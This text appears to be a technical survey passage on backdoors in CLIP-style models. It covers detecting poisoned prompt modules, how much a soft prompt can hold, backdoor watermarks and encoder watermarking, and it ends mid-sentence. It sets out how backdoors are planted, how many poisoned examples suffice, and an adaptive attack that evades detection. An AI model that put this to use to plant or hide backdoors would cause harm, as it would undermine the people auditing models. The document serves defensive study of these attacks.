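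Another approach is to inspect the module's parameters without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites studies in which this approach perfectly separated poisoned low-rank adapters from clean ones for language models with 1.5 billion parameters but was far less reliable at 7 billion.

### How CLIP-Inspector works

*CLIP-Inspector* is designed for a customer who sends data to an outside company and gets back a prompt-tuned CLIP. Before using the model, the customer passes it to an independent auditor, who has all its parameters but no triggered images. The auditor also has a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of these classes. These images can come from a public collection because the backdoor works on images of any kind.

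For each class c on the list, the auditor does the following:

1. Start with random noise δ, with no value larger than 4 on the 0–255 scale.
2. Add it to a batch of 32 pictures and compute the cosine score s_k of every class k.
3. Adjust the noise to minimise

$$L_c(\delta)=-\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

4. Repeat for one pass over the pictures, about 32 steps, cutting the noise back to its limit after each step.
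5. Record the average loss, and measure on other pictures how often the finished noise produces class c.

The loss compares class c only with its strongest competitor, the class that the noise has to overcome. For models with Bai's backdoor, noise found with this loss produced the target class on 91% of pictures, averaged over four datasets. A standard classification loss gave 81%, and only raising the score of class c gave 78%.

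A backdoored class should combine a high success rate with a low loss. The auditor therefore computes

$$S(c)=\frac{\text{ASR}(c)-\mu_{\text{ASR}}}{\sigma_{\text{ASR}}}-\frac{\text{loss}(c)-\mu_{\text{loss}}}{\sigma_{\text{loss}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all classes of the same model. The auditor then rescales the values of S in the same way, so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the highest value is at least 2, the model counts as backdoored, and the class with that value is the suspected target.

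### Detection results

The main test used 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. The attacks were Bai's BadCLIP and versions of Blended, SIBA (faint noise on about 3% of the pixels) and WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) adapted to train the prompt network.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly (94%), flagging 38 of the 40 backdoored models and clearing nine of the ten clean ones. That accuracy slightly overstates its performance, because a detector that flagged every model would have scored 80%. A better measure is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. This was 0.973, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

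The team compared CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, a later method that also looks for triggers covering few pixels. On the same measure, Neural Cleanse scored 0.495 and Pixel Backdoor scored 0.687. CLIP-Inspector named the correct target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three classes. Pixel Backdoor found 24 targets with 55 false alarms, and Neural Cleanse found four with 140. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 classes in less than an hour on one GPU, while the other two took six and eight hours.

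Neural Cleanse failed because it can change a picture visibly, which let it find a trigger that worked on over 99% of images even in a clean model. CLIP-Inspector prevents this by limiting the noise. Its limit is the same one Bai's attack uses, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But it did about as well on Blended and SIBA, whose triggers exceed the limit, so it doesn't need to reproduce the attacker's trigger exactly.

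The method doesn't depend on where the backdoor is, because it tests the whole classifier's behaviour. The team also applied it unchanged to image encoders poisoned with three visible patterns and found the target class each time. They did not test it on encoder attacks built to resist detection, such as Liang's BadCLIP.

### When detection fails

The three wrong verdicts were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types, a missed WaNet backdoor in a model for textures and a missed Bai backdoor in a model for satellite images. The team attribute all three to classes that are hard to tell apart. If two classes have similar descriptions, a little noise can push an image from one to the other without any backdoor, so the target class no longer stands out.

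This explanation fits the aircraft dataset, where a clean model classifies only 37% of images correctly even for classes seen in training, but it fits the satellite dataset less well, since accuracy there is 91%. Another possible cause is that the satellite dataset has only ten classes. When one of n classes stands out and the rest are equal, its rescaled score can be at most √(n − 1), which is 7 for 50 classes but only 3 for ten. If a class without a backdoor stands out just as much among the ten, both score exactly 2, and any further variation can hide the backdoor.

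The threshold of 2 is also a problem for large sets of classes. If the scores of 50 innocent classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 in about two out of three clean models. In the test, only one of ten clean models exceeded it. An extra condition in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* may explain this, since it discards a score if the reconstructed trigger works on fewer than half of the pictures. The clean Caltech101 model would pass on that condition alone, because its highest trigger success rate was 34%. The stated decision rule doesn't include this condition, and ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

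A real audit may also have to cover more classes than the experiments did, where the list held at most 50 and always included the true target. With 1,000 classes, an auditor would have to run 20 times as many searches or risk leaving the target out. The number of pictures matters too. With 100 instead of 1,000, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers for Bai's attack fell from 95% to 60%.

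An attacker who knows about the search can try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. The team tested such an attack by adding a second phase to Bai's training, in which the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and trains the network to give the correct class when the trigger is slightly altered. This lowered the ASR from 99% to 64% on seen classes and from 97% to 48% on unseen ones.

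The team report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of ten such models. They count the human-actions model as a miss because its reconstructed trigger worked on only 31% of pictures. The texture model's trigger worked on 32%, so it should also count as a miss under the same condition, leaving seven detections. One adaptive attack is not enough to support the team's conclusion that evading the search inevitably weakens the attack. A different training method might hide the backdoor while weakening the attack less.

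### Repairing the prompt

The auditor can also use the reconstructed trigger to help remove the backdoor. The auditor adds the noise for the suspected target class to clean labelled images and trains the prompt network to classify them correctly. Unlike detection, this needs labelled images from the customer's task. A few training steps brought the average ASR below 10% for every attack.

| Attack | Targets found, of 10 models | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
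|---|---|---|---|
| Bai's BadCLIP | 9 | 98.5% | 7.6% |
| Blended | 10 | 99.7% | 7.6% |
| SIBA | 10 | 66.3% | 5.8% |
| WaNet | 8 | 93.0% | 5.3% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point for three of the attacks and rose by two points for SIBA. *CLIP-Inspector* doesn't report triggered accuracy after the repair or test whether the attacker could find a new trigger for the repaired model.

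A customer with enough labelled data can more simply discard the suspicious prompt and train a new one on a public copy of CLIP, which removes the backdoor completely. Repair makes more sense when the customer has too few labelled images to train a good prompt, or can't train one without the provider. Someone who has copied a prompt could use the same search and repair to remove the owner's backdoor watermark.

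## How much can a small module hold?

Bai's BadCLIP shows that a small prompt network can hold at least one backdoor. Yang and colleagues argue that soft prompts are too small for the backdoor methods designed for CLIP's encoders, and those methods failed in prompts in their experiments. Both results can be right because people use "capacity" to mean several things. It can refer to whether any setting of the module's parameters would link a trigger to a target class, whether training finds such a setting from a few poisoned images, or how many triggers one module can carry.

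### Counting parameters

CoOp's default prompt has 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers. ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP that most prompt papers use, has 149.62 million parameters, according to *Consistency-guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2023). The table gives the sizes of common modules and their shares of that total.

| Module | Trained parameters | Share of CLIP |
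|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 2,048 | 0.001% |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 8,192 | 0.005% |
| PromptSRC | about 32,000 | 0.02% |
| CoCoOp | 35,360 | 0.02% |
| Linear probe, 1,000 classes | 513,000 | 0.34% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 520,000 | 0.35% |
| MaPLe | 3.55 million | 2.4% |

The figures for CoCoOp, MaPLe and the short CoOp prompt come from Khattak and colleagues, and those for PromptSRC and CLIP-Adapter from *HGCLIP* (2023), a study of prompts for classes arranged in a hierarchy. A low-rank update has no standard size, but at rank 4 it trains 6,144 numbers for each 768-by-768 matrix it changes.

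Papers often report slightly higher shares, such as 2.85% for MaPLe, which implies a total of about 125 million parameters. Leaving out CLIP's table of word vectors, about 25 million parameters, would explain the difference.

Yang's team put soft prompts at "typically less than 0.1%" of CLIP. That is true of CoOp, CoCoOp and PromptSRC, and of the method in *Differentiable Prompt Learning for Vision Language Models* (2025), which searches for the best arrangement of prompt vectors for each dataset. Its prompts averaged 28,000 parameters and never exceeded 0.096% of the model. But MaPLe, the module in which Yang's team first tried the encoder attacks, trains about 24 times that 0.1% limit.

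The finished MaPLe prompt can hold less than the method's 3.55 million trainable parameters suggest, though. In its standard form, MaPLe puts two learned vectors into each of nine layers of the text encoder, for a total of 9,216 numbers. Nearly all the other parameters are in nine linear coupling layers, with 393,984 parameters each, which turn these vectors into vectors for the image encoder. Because the coupling layers never process an image, a developer could compute their output once after training, keep the resulting 13,824 numbers and delete the layers without changing any prediction. The stored prompt would then have 23,040 numbers, or 0.015% of CLIP's parameter count.

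The coupling layers therefore affect which prompt training finds, but the finished prompt can't do anything that 23,040 freely chosen numbers couldn't. Khattak and colleagues also tried sharing a single coupling layer across all nine depths. This cut the number of trained parameters about ninefold, while the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes fell only from 78.55% to 78.11%. Unlike the coupling layers, CoCoOp's small network has to stay in the finished model because its output depends on each image.

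Even the smallest of these modules has more than enough storage for a simple rule. At 16 bits per number, CoOp's 8,192 numbers hold about 131,000 bits, while specifying one target class out of 1,000 takes ten bits. The module also doesn't need to store a picture of the trigger if the frozen image encoder already gives triggered images different vectors from clean ones. However, having enough storage doesn't guarantee that the module can use it for this purpose.

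### Encoder attacks moved into prompts

Yang's team used three attacks made for CLIP's encoders to train soft prompts instead, keeping each attack's original settings. The attacks were BadEncoder, Liang's BadCLIP and mmPoison, which poisons image-text training data. The team compared them with BWAP, its own adaptation of backdoors for ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the results for MaPLe prompts, with clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate (ASR). The BWAP and unmarked rows give clean accuracy on classes seen in training.

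| Method | ImageNet | Caltech101 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 77.29% / – | 97.87% / – | 95.22% / – |
| BadEncoder | 0.18% / 0% | 1.29% / 0% | 4.91% / 0% |
| mmPoison | 76.86% / 0% | 97.03% / 0% | 95.53% / 0% |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 77.67% / 0.22% | 97.15% / 7.42% | 96.17% / 3.98% |
| BWAP with BadNet | 76.70% / 99.50% | 97.60% / 99.20% | 94.50% / 98.90% |
| BWAP with WaNet | 76.60% / 99.70% | 97.50% / 99.60% | 94.80% / 99.90% |
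| BWAP with Grond | 76.28% / 98.50% | 97.40% / 98.40% | 94.71% / 99.61% |

The 7.42% for Liang's BadCLIP probably doesn't indicate even a weak backdoor. Yang's team repeated the test with CoCoOp, PromptSRC and ATPrompt, a newer method that adds words for general attributes to the prompt. Across the four kinds of prompt, the ASR was between 7.4% and 8.7% on Caltech101, between 3.7% and 4.7% on pets and below 0.3% on ImageNet, so it depended on the dataset and hardly at all on the module. We would expect this if the only images classified as the target class really belonged to it. Yang's team don't name the target classes of these attacks, so readers can't check this.

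BadEncoder did worse still, because it destroyed the classifier. The model's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.18%, and random guessing among the roughly 500 possible classes would give 0.2%. Clean accuracy on seen classes stayed below 10% on every dataset and with every kind of prompt. With PromptSRC on pets, BadEncoder had an ASR of 29%, but the model classified only 4.6% of clean images correctly. A broken classifier that happens to favour one class would give the same result, and the statistical test found no significant evidence of a watermark.

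### How BWAP is trained

BWAP (backdoor-based watermarking for soft prompts) trains the prompt vectors with the ordinary backdoor objective while both encoders stay frozen. Triggered images replace their clean originals in the training set. Yang's team made three versions, one each with BadNet's patch, WaNet's slight warping and Grond's trigger. Grond is a 2025 attack also designed to keep the backdoor from showing in the model's parameters. The target is an extra class called "Target", which contains no real images, and Yang's team included it among the possible answers during testing.

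Yang's team also trained unmarked prompts on the same datasets, which gives a baseline for measuring the loss in clean accuracy. The figures below are averages over the three triggers and three datasets.

| Prompt | ASR of BWAP | Points lost on seen classes | Points lost on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 97.2–99.6% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| MaPLe | 98.4–99.9% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| PromptSRC | 98.0–99.6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

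Losses of half a point may just be variation between experiments. Khattak's team, for example, measured 76.66% for an unmarked MaPLe prompt on ImageNet, against 77.29% here. The loss of about three points with CoCoOp is harder to explain this way, since it appears with every trigger.

CoCoOp and PromptSRC train about the same number of parameters, so that can't explain why marking harms CoCoOp so much more. A likelier reason is that PromptSRC and MaPLe can change the image vectors and move triggered images away from clean ones, while CoCoOp can only use the difference that the frozen image encoder already produces between them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the three methods also differ in how they train.

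BWAP's backdoor replaces nearly every correct answer on triggered images. The mark raised the misclassification rate on these images by about 70 percentage points on ImageNet and by 91 to 98 points on the other two datasets. The increase is smaller on ImageNet because the model already misclassifies many of the images with an unmarked prompt.

### Why the encoder attacks failed

Yang's team give three connected reasons for the failures. The attacks were designed to change a very large number of parameters, but a prompt has few. Prompt training also uses few poisoned images. Finally, the backdoor's goal of producing a wrong answer conflicts with the main task, so overriding the correct classification takes many parameter changes and a lot of data.

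Their own results rule out the strongest version of this argument. BWAP works with the same frozen encoders and the same prompts, and it also requires wrong answers. Bai's BadCLIP is a second counterexample. These prompts therefore have enough parameters to hold one trigger, and an opposed goal doesn't by itself prevent success.

Both successful methods apply a classification loss to the final answer and directly reward the target class on triggered images. The encoder attacks use other losses, which may not suit a prompt. BadEncoder's loss, for instance, compares only image vectors, which CoCoOp leaves unchanged. The original loss would have the same value for every CoCoOp prompt, so training could not reduce it, however large the prompt. Yang's team don't explain how they adapted the loss, or why clean accuracy collapsed.

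For Liang's BadCLIP, the amount of poisoned data is a plausible cause. The original attack poisons 1,500 pairs, or 0.3% of its training data. Each prompt in this test trains on 16 images per seen class, which comes to about 8,000 images on ImageNet, 800 on Caltech101 and 300 on pets. If Yang's team also poisoned 0.3%, they poisoned about 24 images on ImageNet, two or three on Caltech101 and one on pets. Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, and their attacks used between 75 and 300.

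BWAP changes the loss, the trigger and the target class at once, so it isn't a controlled comparison. It may also change the share of poisoned images, for which the paper only refers to the settings of the original attacks. The invented target class could make BWAP's task easier, because the prompt only has to match the text vector of "Target" to the triggered images. With a real class such as "banana", the prompt also has to keep the text vector close to photographs of real bananas. Bai's attack succeeds with a real target class, but it also optimises the trigger.

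A better test would train Liang's attack into a prompt several times, varying only the number of poisoned images. Another would keep BWAP's data and trigger and change only the loss. Yang's team present their comparison as a preliminary look at what happens when someone adapts the encoder attacks naively, and it supports that narrower claim.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a model's spare capacity exactly for classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Given a set H of classifiers that training could produce, a distribution D of ordinary inputs and the true classifier h\*, they ask how many extra sets of inputs the model could label freely without affecting its ordinary answers.

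The model can memorize k sets X₁ to X_k, which must not overlap, if for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k there is a classifier ĥ in H such that

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^{*}(x)\big]=1$$

The largest such k is the memorization capacity. For a backdoor, each X_i consists of the images that carry one particular trigger.

Suppose every clean input is a point (u, 0) with u between −1 and 1, and its correct class is the sign of u. The model is a linear classifier that returns the sign of w₁u + w₂v for a point (u, v). Clean inputs require only that w₁ be positive. They put no condition on w₂, because v is always zero. A trigger that moves each point to (u, 2) can use this freedom:

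- With weights (1, 1), the score of a triggered point is u + 2, which is always positive.
- With weights (1, −1), the score is u − 2, which is always negative.

The trigger can therefore force either class while all clean answers stay correct. If clean inputs filled the whole square, any change to w₂ would misclassify some of them, so there would be no room for this trigger. A third coordinate that clean inputs don't use would make room for a second, independent trigger. In general, linear classifiers on d coordinates have a capacity of at least d − s when the clean data occupy s dimensions.

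Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor meeting their conditions exists if and only if the capacity for the available triggers is at least 1. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k triggers at once. With enough unused dimensions, a trigger in a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data doesn't use.

Their theorem also bears on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. When the capacity is at least 1, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is proportional to

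$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the failure rate the attacker accepts on triggered inputs and δ is the probability that the attack doesn't reach it. VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The formula contains neither the number of clean examples nor the poisoned share, which fits what Carlini and Terzis observed in CLIP.

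The guarantee also requires fewer poisoned examples when H is simpler. A smaller module could therefore reduce the data an attacker needs, as long as it still has enough capacity for the trigger. But the theorem assumes a learner that fits the clean and poisoned data perfectly, which ordinary prompt training may not do.

The theory does support Yang's point about opposed goals when the trigger is faint. If the trigger in the example moves points only to (u, 0.1), the weights (1, 11) still classify every triggered point as positive, but the classifier is now eleven times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first. Slight noise in that coordinate could change the answer for a clean image. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner that must keep a safety margin around its decision boundary can't fit all the poisoned data if the trigger moves inputs by no more than that margin.

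CLIP's scoring formula imposes a similar restriction on CoOp. It scales every text vector to length 1 and keeps the temperature fixed, so a prompt can change the direction of the text vectors but not their length. The more the prompt turns them towards a faint trigger, the less the scores depend on the picture's content. This may be why a backdoor in a fixed text prompt reduces clean accuracy somewhat or needs a stronger trigger, though Manoj and Blum don't calculate capacities for CLIP or prompts.

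With few training images, the module appears to have more freedom than the theory allows. Ten classes with 16 images each give 160 image vectors, which span at most 160 of the 512 dimensions, so training constrains a linear probe in at most 160 directions. New clean photographs will have components in some of the other 352, and a trigger that seems harmless during training could still cause errors on them.

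### What a prompt can make a frozen transformer do

How much a module can memorize depends on which classifiers it can produce. For a soft prompt, those classifiers depend on the frozen network around it. Theoretical results differ greatly between a network built so that its prompt controls its output and a single ordinary layer.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a specially constructed transformer can approximate any reasonably smooth function when given the right prompt. The construction divides inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. The transformer is built to compute any of them, and the prompt selects which one.

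The index can be very long. If inputs and outputs each consist of ten numbers rounded to one of two levels, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and a function can assign any of 1,024 outputs to each one. Selecting one such function takes 10,240 two-level numbers. The result shows that prompting itself has no built-in limit, but CLIP's encoders weren't built this way, so it doesn't guarantee that a prompt for CLIP can implement a given backdoor.

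For a single layer of an ordinary transformer, Wang and colleagues prove that some very small datasets are beyond any prompt, however long. The reason lies in attention, the step in which a transformer updates a token's vector with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. Let x be the token that the layer updates, X the input and P the prompt. With one attention head, the result is

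$$\mathrm{Att}(x,[P,X])=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Att}(x,X)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Att}(x,P)$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. The prompt's contribution, Att(x, P), is the same for every input that contains the same x. The prompt can therefore only pull the results for all these inputs towards one common point.

Imagine two inputs with the same x, and suppose attention gives (1, 0) for one and (−1, 0) for the other. Training should change these to (0, 1) and (0, −1). To pull the first result up to (0, 1), the prompt's point has to lie above the horizontal axis. To pull the second down to (0, −1), it has to lie below. No prompt can do both, and adding more vectors doesn't help. A low-rank update can do it easily, because it changes the layer's own matrix. In this example, an update of rank 1 is enough:

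$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (−1, 0) into (0, −1). The example leaves out the rest of the layer, which the proof includes.

Wang's team also compare how many parameters prompt tuning and LoRA need to memorize n training examples in a single layer. For a prompt, the number grows at least in proportion to n and might grow faster, while for LoRA a number proportional to n is enough. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) cites a related proof that prompt tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

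These limits don't rule out a backdoor in CLIP's prompts. The ViT-B/16 image encoder has 12 layers, and after the first, the class vector can differ between a clean image and its triggered copy. The two images then no longer have the same x, so a prompt in a later layer can affect them differently.

For networks with several layers, Wang's team give conditions under which a prompt can learn only invertible functions, which never give two inputs the same output. This does not rule out backdoors, which send many images to one class. The theorem concerns exact output vectors, while a classifier only has to give one class the highest score. Ordinary classification also sends many images to one class, and prompts learn it well. BWAP's results show directly that real prompts can express at least one trigger.

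### Longer prompts and several marks

Most experiments that vary the size of a prompt measure only clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues lengthened CoOp's prompt on ImageNet from four vectors to 60, which gave it 30,720 parameters. Accuracy on seen classes barely changed (from 76.5% to 76.2%), but accuracy on unseen classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%. CoCoOp, with slightly more parameters, reached 70.4% on unseen classes. Khattak's team also found that lengthening MaPLe's prompts maintained accuracy on seen classes but reduced it on unseen ones.

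An owner who lengthens a prompt to make room for a mark may therefore lose accuracy on new classes. These experiments don't show whether the longer prompt would hold a backdoor better. Neither do the results from Yang's team, which used the standard length and depth for each prompt method. Low-rank modules can hold backdoors in language models, as the poisoned adapters in the studies Khilar cites show, but those adapters work in much larger networks and on a different task.

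A test of SWAP, the watermark that fixes the order of made-up classes' scores, gives some direct evidence that one prompt can hold more than one mark. On Caltech101, Yang's team trained a second SWAP mark, with four other made-up classes, into prompts that already had one.

| Prompt | First mark before | First mark after | Second mark | Change in accuracy on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
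| CoCoOp | 99.67% | 99.68% | 96.97% | −0.1 points |
| MaPLe | 99.99% | 100% | 98.77% | −0.8 points |
| PromptSRC | 99.94% | 99.23% | 97.55% | −0.3 points |

The middle columns give the share of test images on which the mark was readable. Both marks worked in all three kinds of prompt, including the two with only about 30,000 parameters. Yang's team also raised the number of ordered classes in a single mark and found that this had little effect on accuracy or on how reliably they could read the mark.

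SWAP marks may be easier to combine than backdoors because they appear on every image and need no trigger. With two backdoors, the prompt would have to distinguish the two triggers as well as recognise each one. The test also stopped at two marks, with no sign that the prompts had reached capacity.

The memorization theory does provide an upper limit for CoOp. With two classes, CoOp chooses the class whose text vector, scaled to length 1, has the larger dot product with the image vector. This is a linear classifier on 512 numbers, with a VC dimension of 512. Manoj and Blum show that memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, so a two-class CoOp prompt can't hold more than 512 independent triggers, whether it has four vectors or 60. Every direction that clean images use leaves less room for triggers. The limit doesn't apply to MaPLe and PromptSRC, which change the image vectors,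 or to CoCoOp, which changes the text vectors for each image.

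## How can the owner of an encoder mark the models built on it?

An encoder has far more room for a mark than a small module does, but its owner has to embed the mark before other people choose the task, the classes and the module. A backdoor watermark whose target class is "banana" can't show up in a traffic-sign classifier, which has no such class. The owner may also be limited to seeing the class names that the finished service returns.

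Some schemes change the vectors the encoder produces for images containing a trigger, so that almost any classifier built on the encoder responds to the trigger in a recognisable way. Others put the mark only in the vectors, so the owner needs access to them to check it.

### An untargeted watermark

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, did without a target class. They start from a clean encoder f and train a marked encoder f′ to minimise

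$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\cos\big(f(x),f'(x\oplus b)\big)-\eta\operatorname*{mean}_x\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big)$$

where b is the trigger and η is 0.5. The first term turns the vector of a triggered image away from the vector that the clean encoder gives the same image without the trigger. The second keeps the vectors of untriggered images where they were. BadEncoder has a similar second term, but it pulls triggered images towards a photograph of the target class. Wu's team need no such photograph, so they don't have to know any of the later classes.

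For example, suppose the clean encoder maps a dog photograph to the vector (3, 0) and a banana photograph to (0, 3). A classifier uses the first number as the score for "dog" and the second as the score for "banana". If the marked encoder maps the dog photograph with the trigger to (0, 3), the cosine similarity to the original vector falls from 1 to 0 and the answer becomes "banana". If it maps the banana photograph with the trigger to (3, 0), the answer becomes "dog". The trigger therefore causes errors in both cases, but not toward the same class. The method doesn't guarantee errors, because a classifier that relies only on a third number that the trigger doesn't change would give the same answer.

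To test a suspicious model M, the owner collects n images that suit its task and sends each one twice, with and without the trigger. The owner claims the model if the answer changes often enough:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[M(x_i)\ne M(x_i\oplus b)\big]>T$$

This requires only predicted labels, and the owner doesn't even need to know the correct ones.

Wu's team tested two image-only encoders, a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained new classifiers on each. The table gives the share of answers that the trigger changed.

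| Encoder | Task | Unmarked encoder | Marked encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | STL10 objects | 22.1% | 91.8% |
| ResNet18 | Traffic signs | 37.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet18 | House numbers | 54.9% | 80.1% |
| ResNet50 | STL10 objects | 7.0% | 90.5% |
| ResNet50 | Traffic signs | 12.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet50 | House numbers | 4.5% | 84.4% |

The ResNet18 results show why the threshold T is hard to set. On house numbers, the trigger changed more than half of an unmarked model's answers. The 10-by-10-pixel trigger covers about a tenth of each 32-by-32 image and probably hides part of the digit. A threshold of 30% would separate all the ResNet50 models correctly but wrongly classify two of the unmarked ResNet18 models as marked. An owner therefore needs to know how unmarked models for the same task respond to the trigger.

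This test is also much weaker for a classifier with two classes than for one with ten. If the classes are equally common, an answer unrelated to the picture would differ from the original answer nine times in ten with ten classes, which is about the rate the marked encoders reached on STL10, but only half the time with two.

Wu's team also trained all layers of the marked models further. The trigger then changed 83% of answers on STL10, 82% on traffic signs and 87% on house numbers. Accuracy on house numbers reached 94%, compared with 66% and 77% for classifiers on the two frozen encoders, so the training had changed the encoder considerably without removing the response to the trigger. The paper doesn't report the rate for unmarked models after the same training, so it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from the mark. Some of its comparison figures also seem to mix the two encoders. For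 traffic signs, the row for retrained last layers combines the accuracy of the marked ResNet18 with the trigger response of the ResNet50.

Pruning weakened the mark substantially only when it also lowered the model's accuracy. After 60% of the ResNet18's parameters were removed, the trigger still changed 88% of answers. Removing 80% of the parameters reduced that figure to 60%, but accuracy also fell from 77% to 65%.

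An untargeted response is also easy to imitate. In *SSL-WM*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) computed a patch from the encoder that had the same effect on 92% of images. An outsider could use such a patch to falsely claim ownership.

### One vector for all triggered images

Lv's team also avoid choosing a target class, but they make the response more distinctive. They train the encoder to give triggered images of every kind nearly the same vector v\*, whatever the images show. If h is the module that a user later adds, with parameters φ, then for every image x

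$$h_\varphi\big(f'(x\oplus b)\big)\approx h_\varphi(v^{*})$$

The owner can't predict which class the module will assign to v\*, but nearly all triggered images should get that class. The owner trains on images from several sources so that the effect carries over to kinds of images they didn't have.

In principle, this argument covers every module that works from the finished image vector, including linear probes, CLIP-Adapter, CoOp and CoCoOp. It doesn't cover visual prompt tuning, MaPLe, PromptSRC or a LoRA update in the image encoder, because these can change the vectors of triggered images and might separate them again.

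To detect the mark, the owner measures how varied the model's answers are. If p_k is the share of images assigned to class k, the Shannon entropy of the answers is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The entropy H of the classes a model predicts for a batch of images, measured in bits, is 0 when every image gets the same class and 3.32 when ten classes are equally common. The owner computes H for several batches of clean images and one batch of triggered images, then checks whether the triggered batch is an outlier. In its simplest form, the outlier index is the distance between the triggered batch's H and the median H of the clean batches, divided by the median distance of the clean batches' H values from that median.

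Suppose five clean batches have entropies of 3.1, 3.2, 3.25, 3.3 and 3.3. Their median is 3.25, and their median distance from that value is 0.05. If the model assigns 95% of triggered images to one class and 5% to another, the entropy is 0.29 and the index is about 59, above the threshold of 3 that Lv and colleagues use to claim a model. The test also works with two classes, where clean answers have an entropy of up to 1.

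Lv's team tested six encoders for images or text on seven downstream tasks. The marked models had an average index of 33.5, and no unmarked model exceeded 1.22. The mark reduced accuracy by an average of 0.41%. On image tasks, pruning 90% of the parameters brought the index below 3, but the pruned models classified only 17.5% of images correctly. The team also report that the mark survives fine-tuning and changes to the input images.

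As with a targeted backdoor, a uniform response is clearer evidence than a high error rate, but users may also notice it more easily.

### SSLGuard and the need for vectors

Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, designed their watermark for companies that let customers query an encoder and receive its vectors. They were concerned with thieves who collect these vectors and train their own encoder to imitate the original. They estimated that pretraining one ResNet-50 encoder cost $5,714, while copying it into a larger network cost $72. In another test, a copy reached 94.4% accuracy on STL10, compared with 94.8% for the original.

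The owner of an SSLGuard encoder keeps three things secret: a set of verification images, a vector and a small network called the decoder. SSLGuard trains the encoder so that the decoder turns the encoder's outputs for the verification images into the secret vector. With any other encoder, the decoder should produce a nearly random vector. Two random vectors of 256 numbers, for instance, typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 with the secret vector would be very unlikely by chance.

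A mark usually disappears when a thief trains a copy, because the thief has no reason to query the encoder with the secret images. Cong and colleagues therefore train their own copy, the shadow encoder, while planting the mark, and adjust the trigger until both encoders respond to it. They report that the mark survives real copying, as well as pruning, fine-tuning and noise added to inputs or outputs.

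SSLGuard doesn't work through an unknown classifier because its decoder needs the encoder's output vector, and a service that returns one of ten class names provides at most 3.3 bits per query. Lv's team tested SSLGuard and their own method on three classification tasks, and only their own method verified ownership. If the user trained only a linear probe or a text prompt, the owner's encoder is unchanged, so an examiner with the model's files should be able to use the decoder to detect the mark at full strength.

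### VLPMarker: a secret matrix for a vector service

CLIP's vectors are harder to mark because customers compare image vectors with text vectors, so a mark that changed only one kind would make the service worse. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service*, leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and multiply every image and text vector by the same secret matrix W before sending it out. They call the method VLPMarker.

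If W is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects the vectors, customers lose nothing. In that case WᵀW is the identity matrix I, so for an image vector v and a text vector t

$$(Wv)\cdot(Wt)=v^{\top}W^{\top}W\,t=v\cdot t$$

All lengths and cosines also stay the same. In the tests, ImageNet accuracy remained at 75.4%, and COCO search results changed by at most 0.2 points.

The owner learns W from 1,024 trigger pairs, each an image and a caption that don't belong together. Training looks for a matrix that brings the two vectors of each pair closer, and after each step it nudges the matrix back towards orthogonality:

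$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,(WW^{\top})W,\qquad\beta=0.01$$

If W stretches some direction by a factor s, this update changes the factor to s + βs(1 − s²). Factors below 1 grow and factors above 1 shrink, so all of them approach 1. Learning the matrix takes less than 30 seconds on one GPU.

These two aims conflict. An exactly orthogonal matrix leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so it can't bring the trigger pairs closer together. Any signal from the trigger pairs must come from W's small deviations from orthogonality.

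This makes the reported strength of the trigger signal surprising. Tang and colleagues report that the average cosine of the trigger pairs rose by 0.39, while their average squared distance fell by only 0.014. But the paper scales the vectors to length 1 before measuring the distance, and for such vectors

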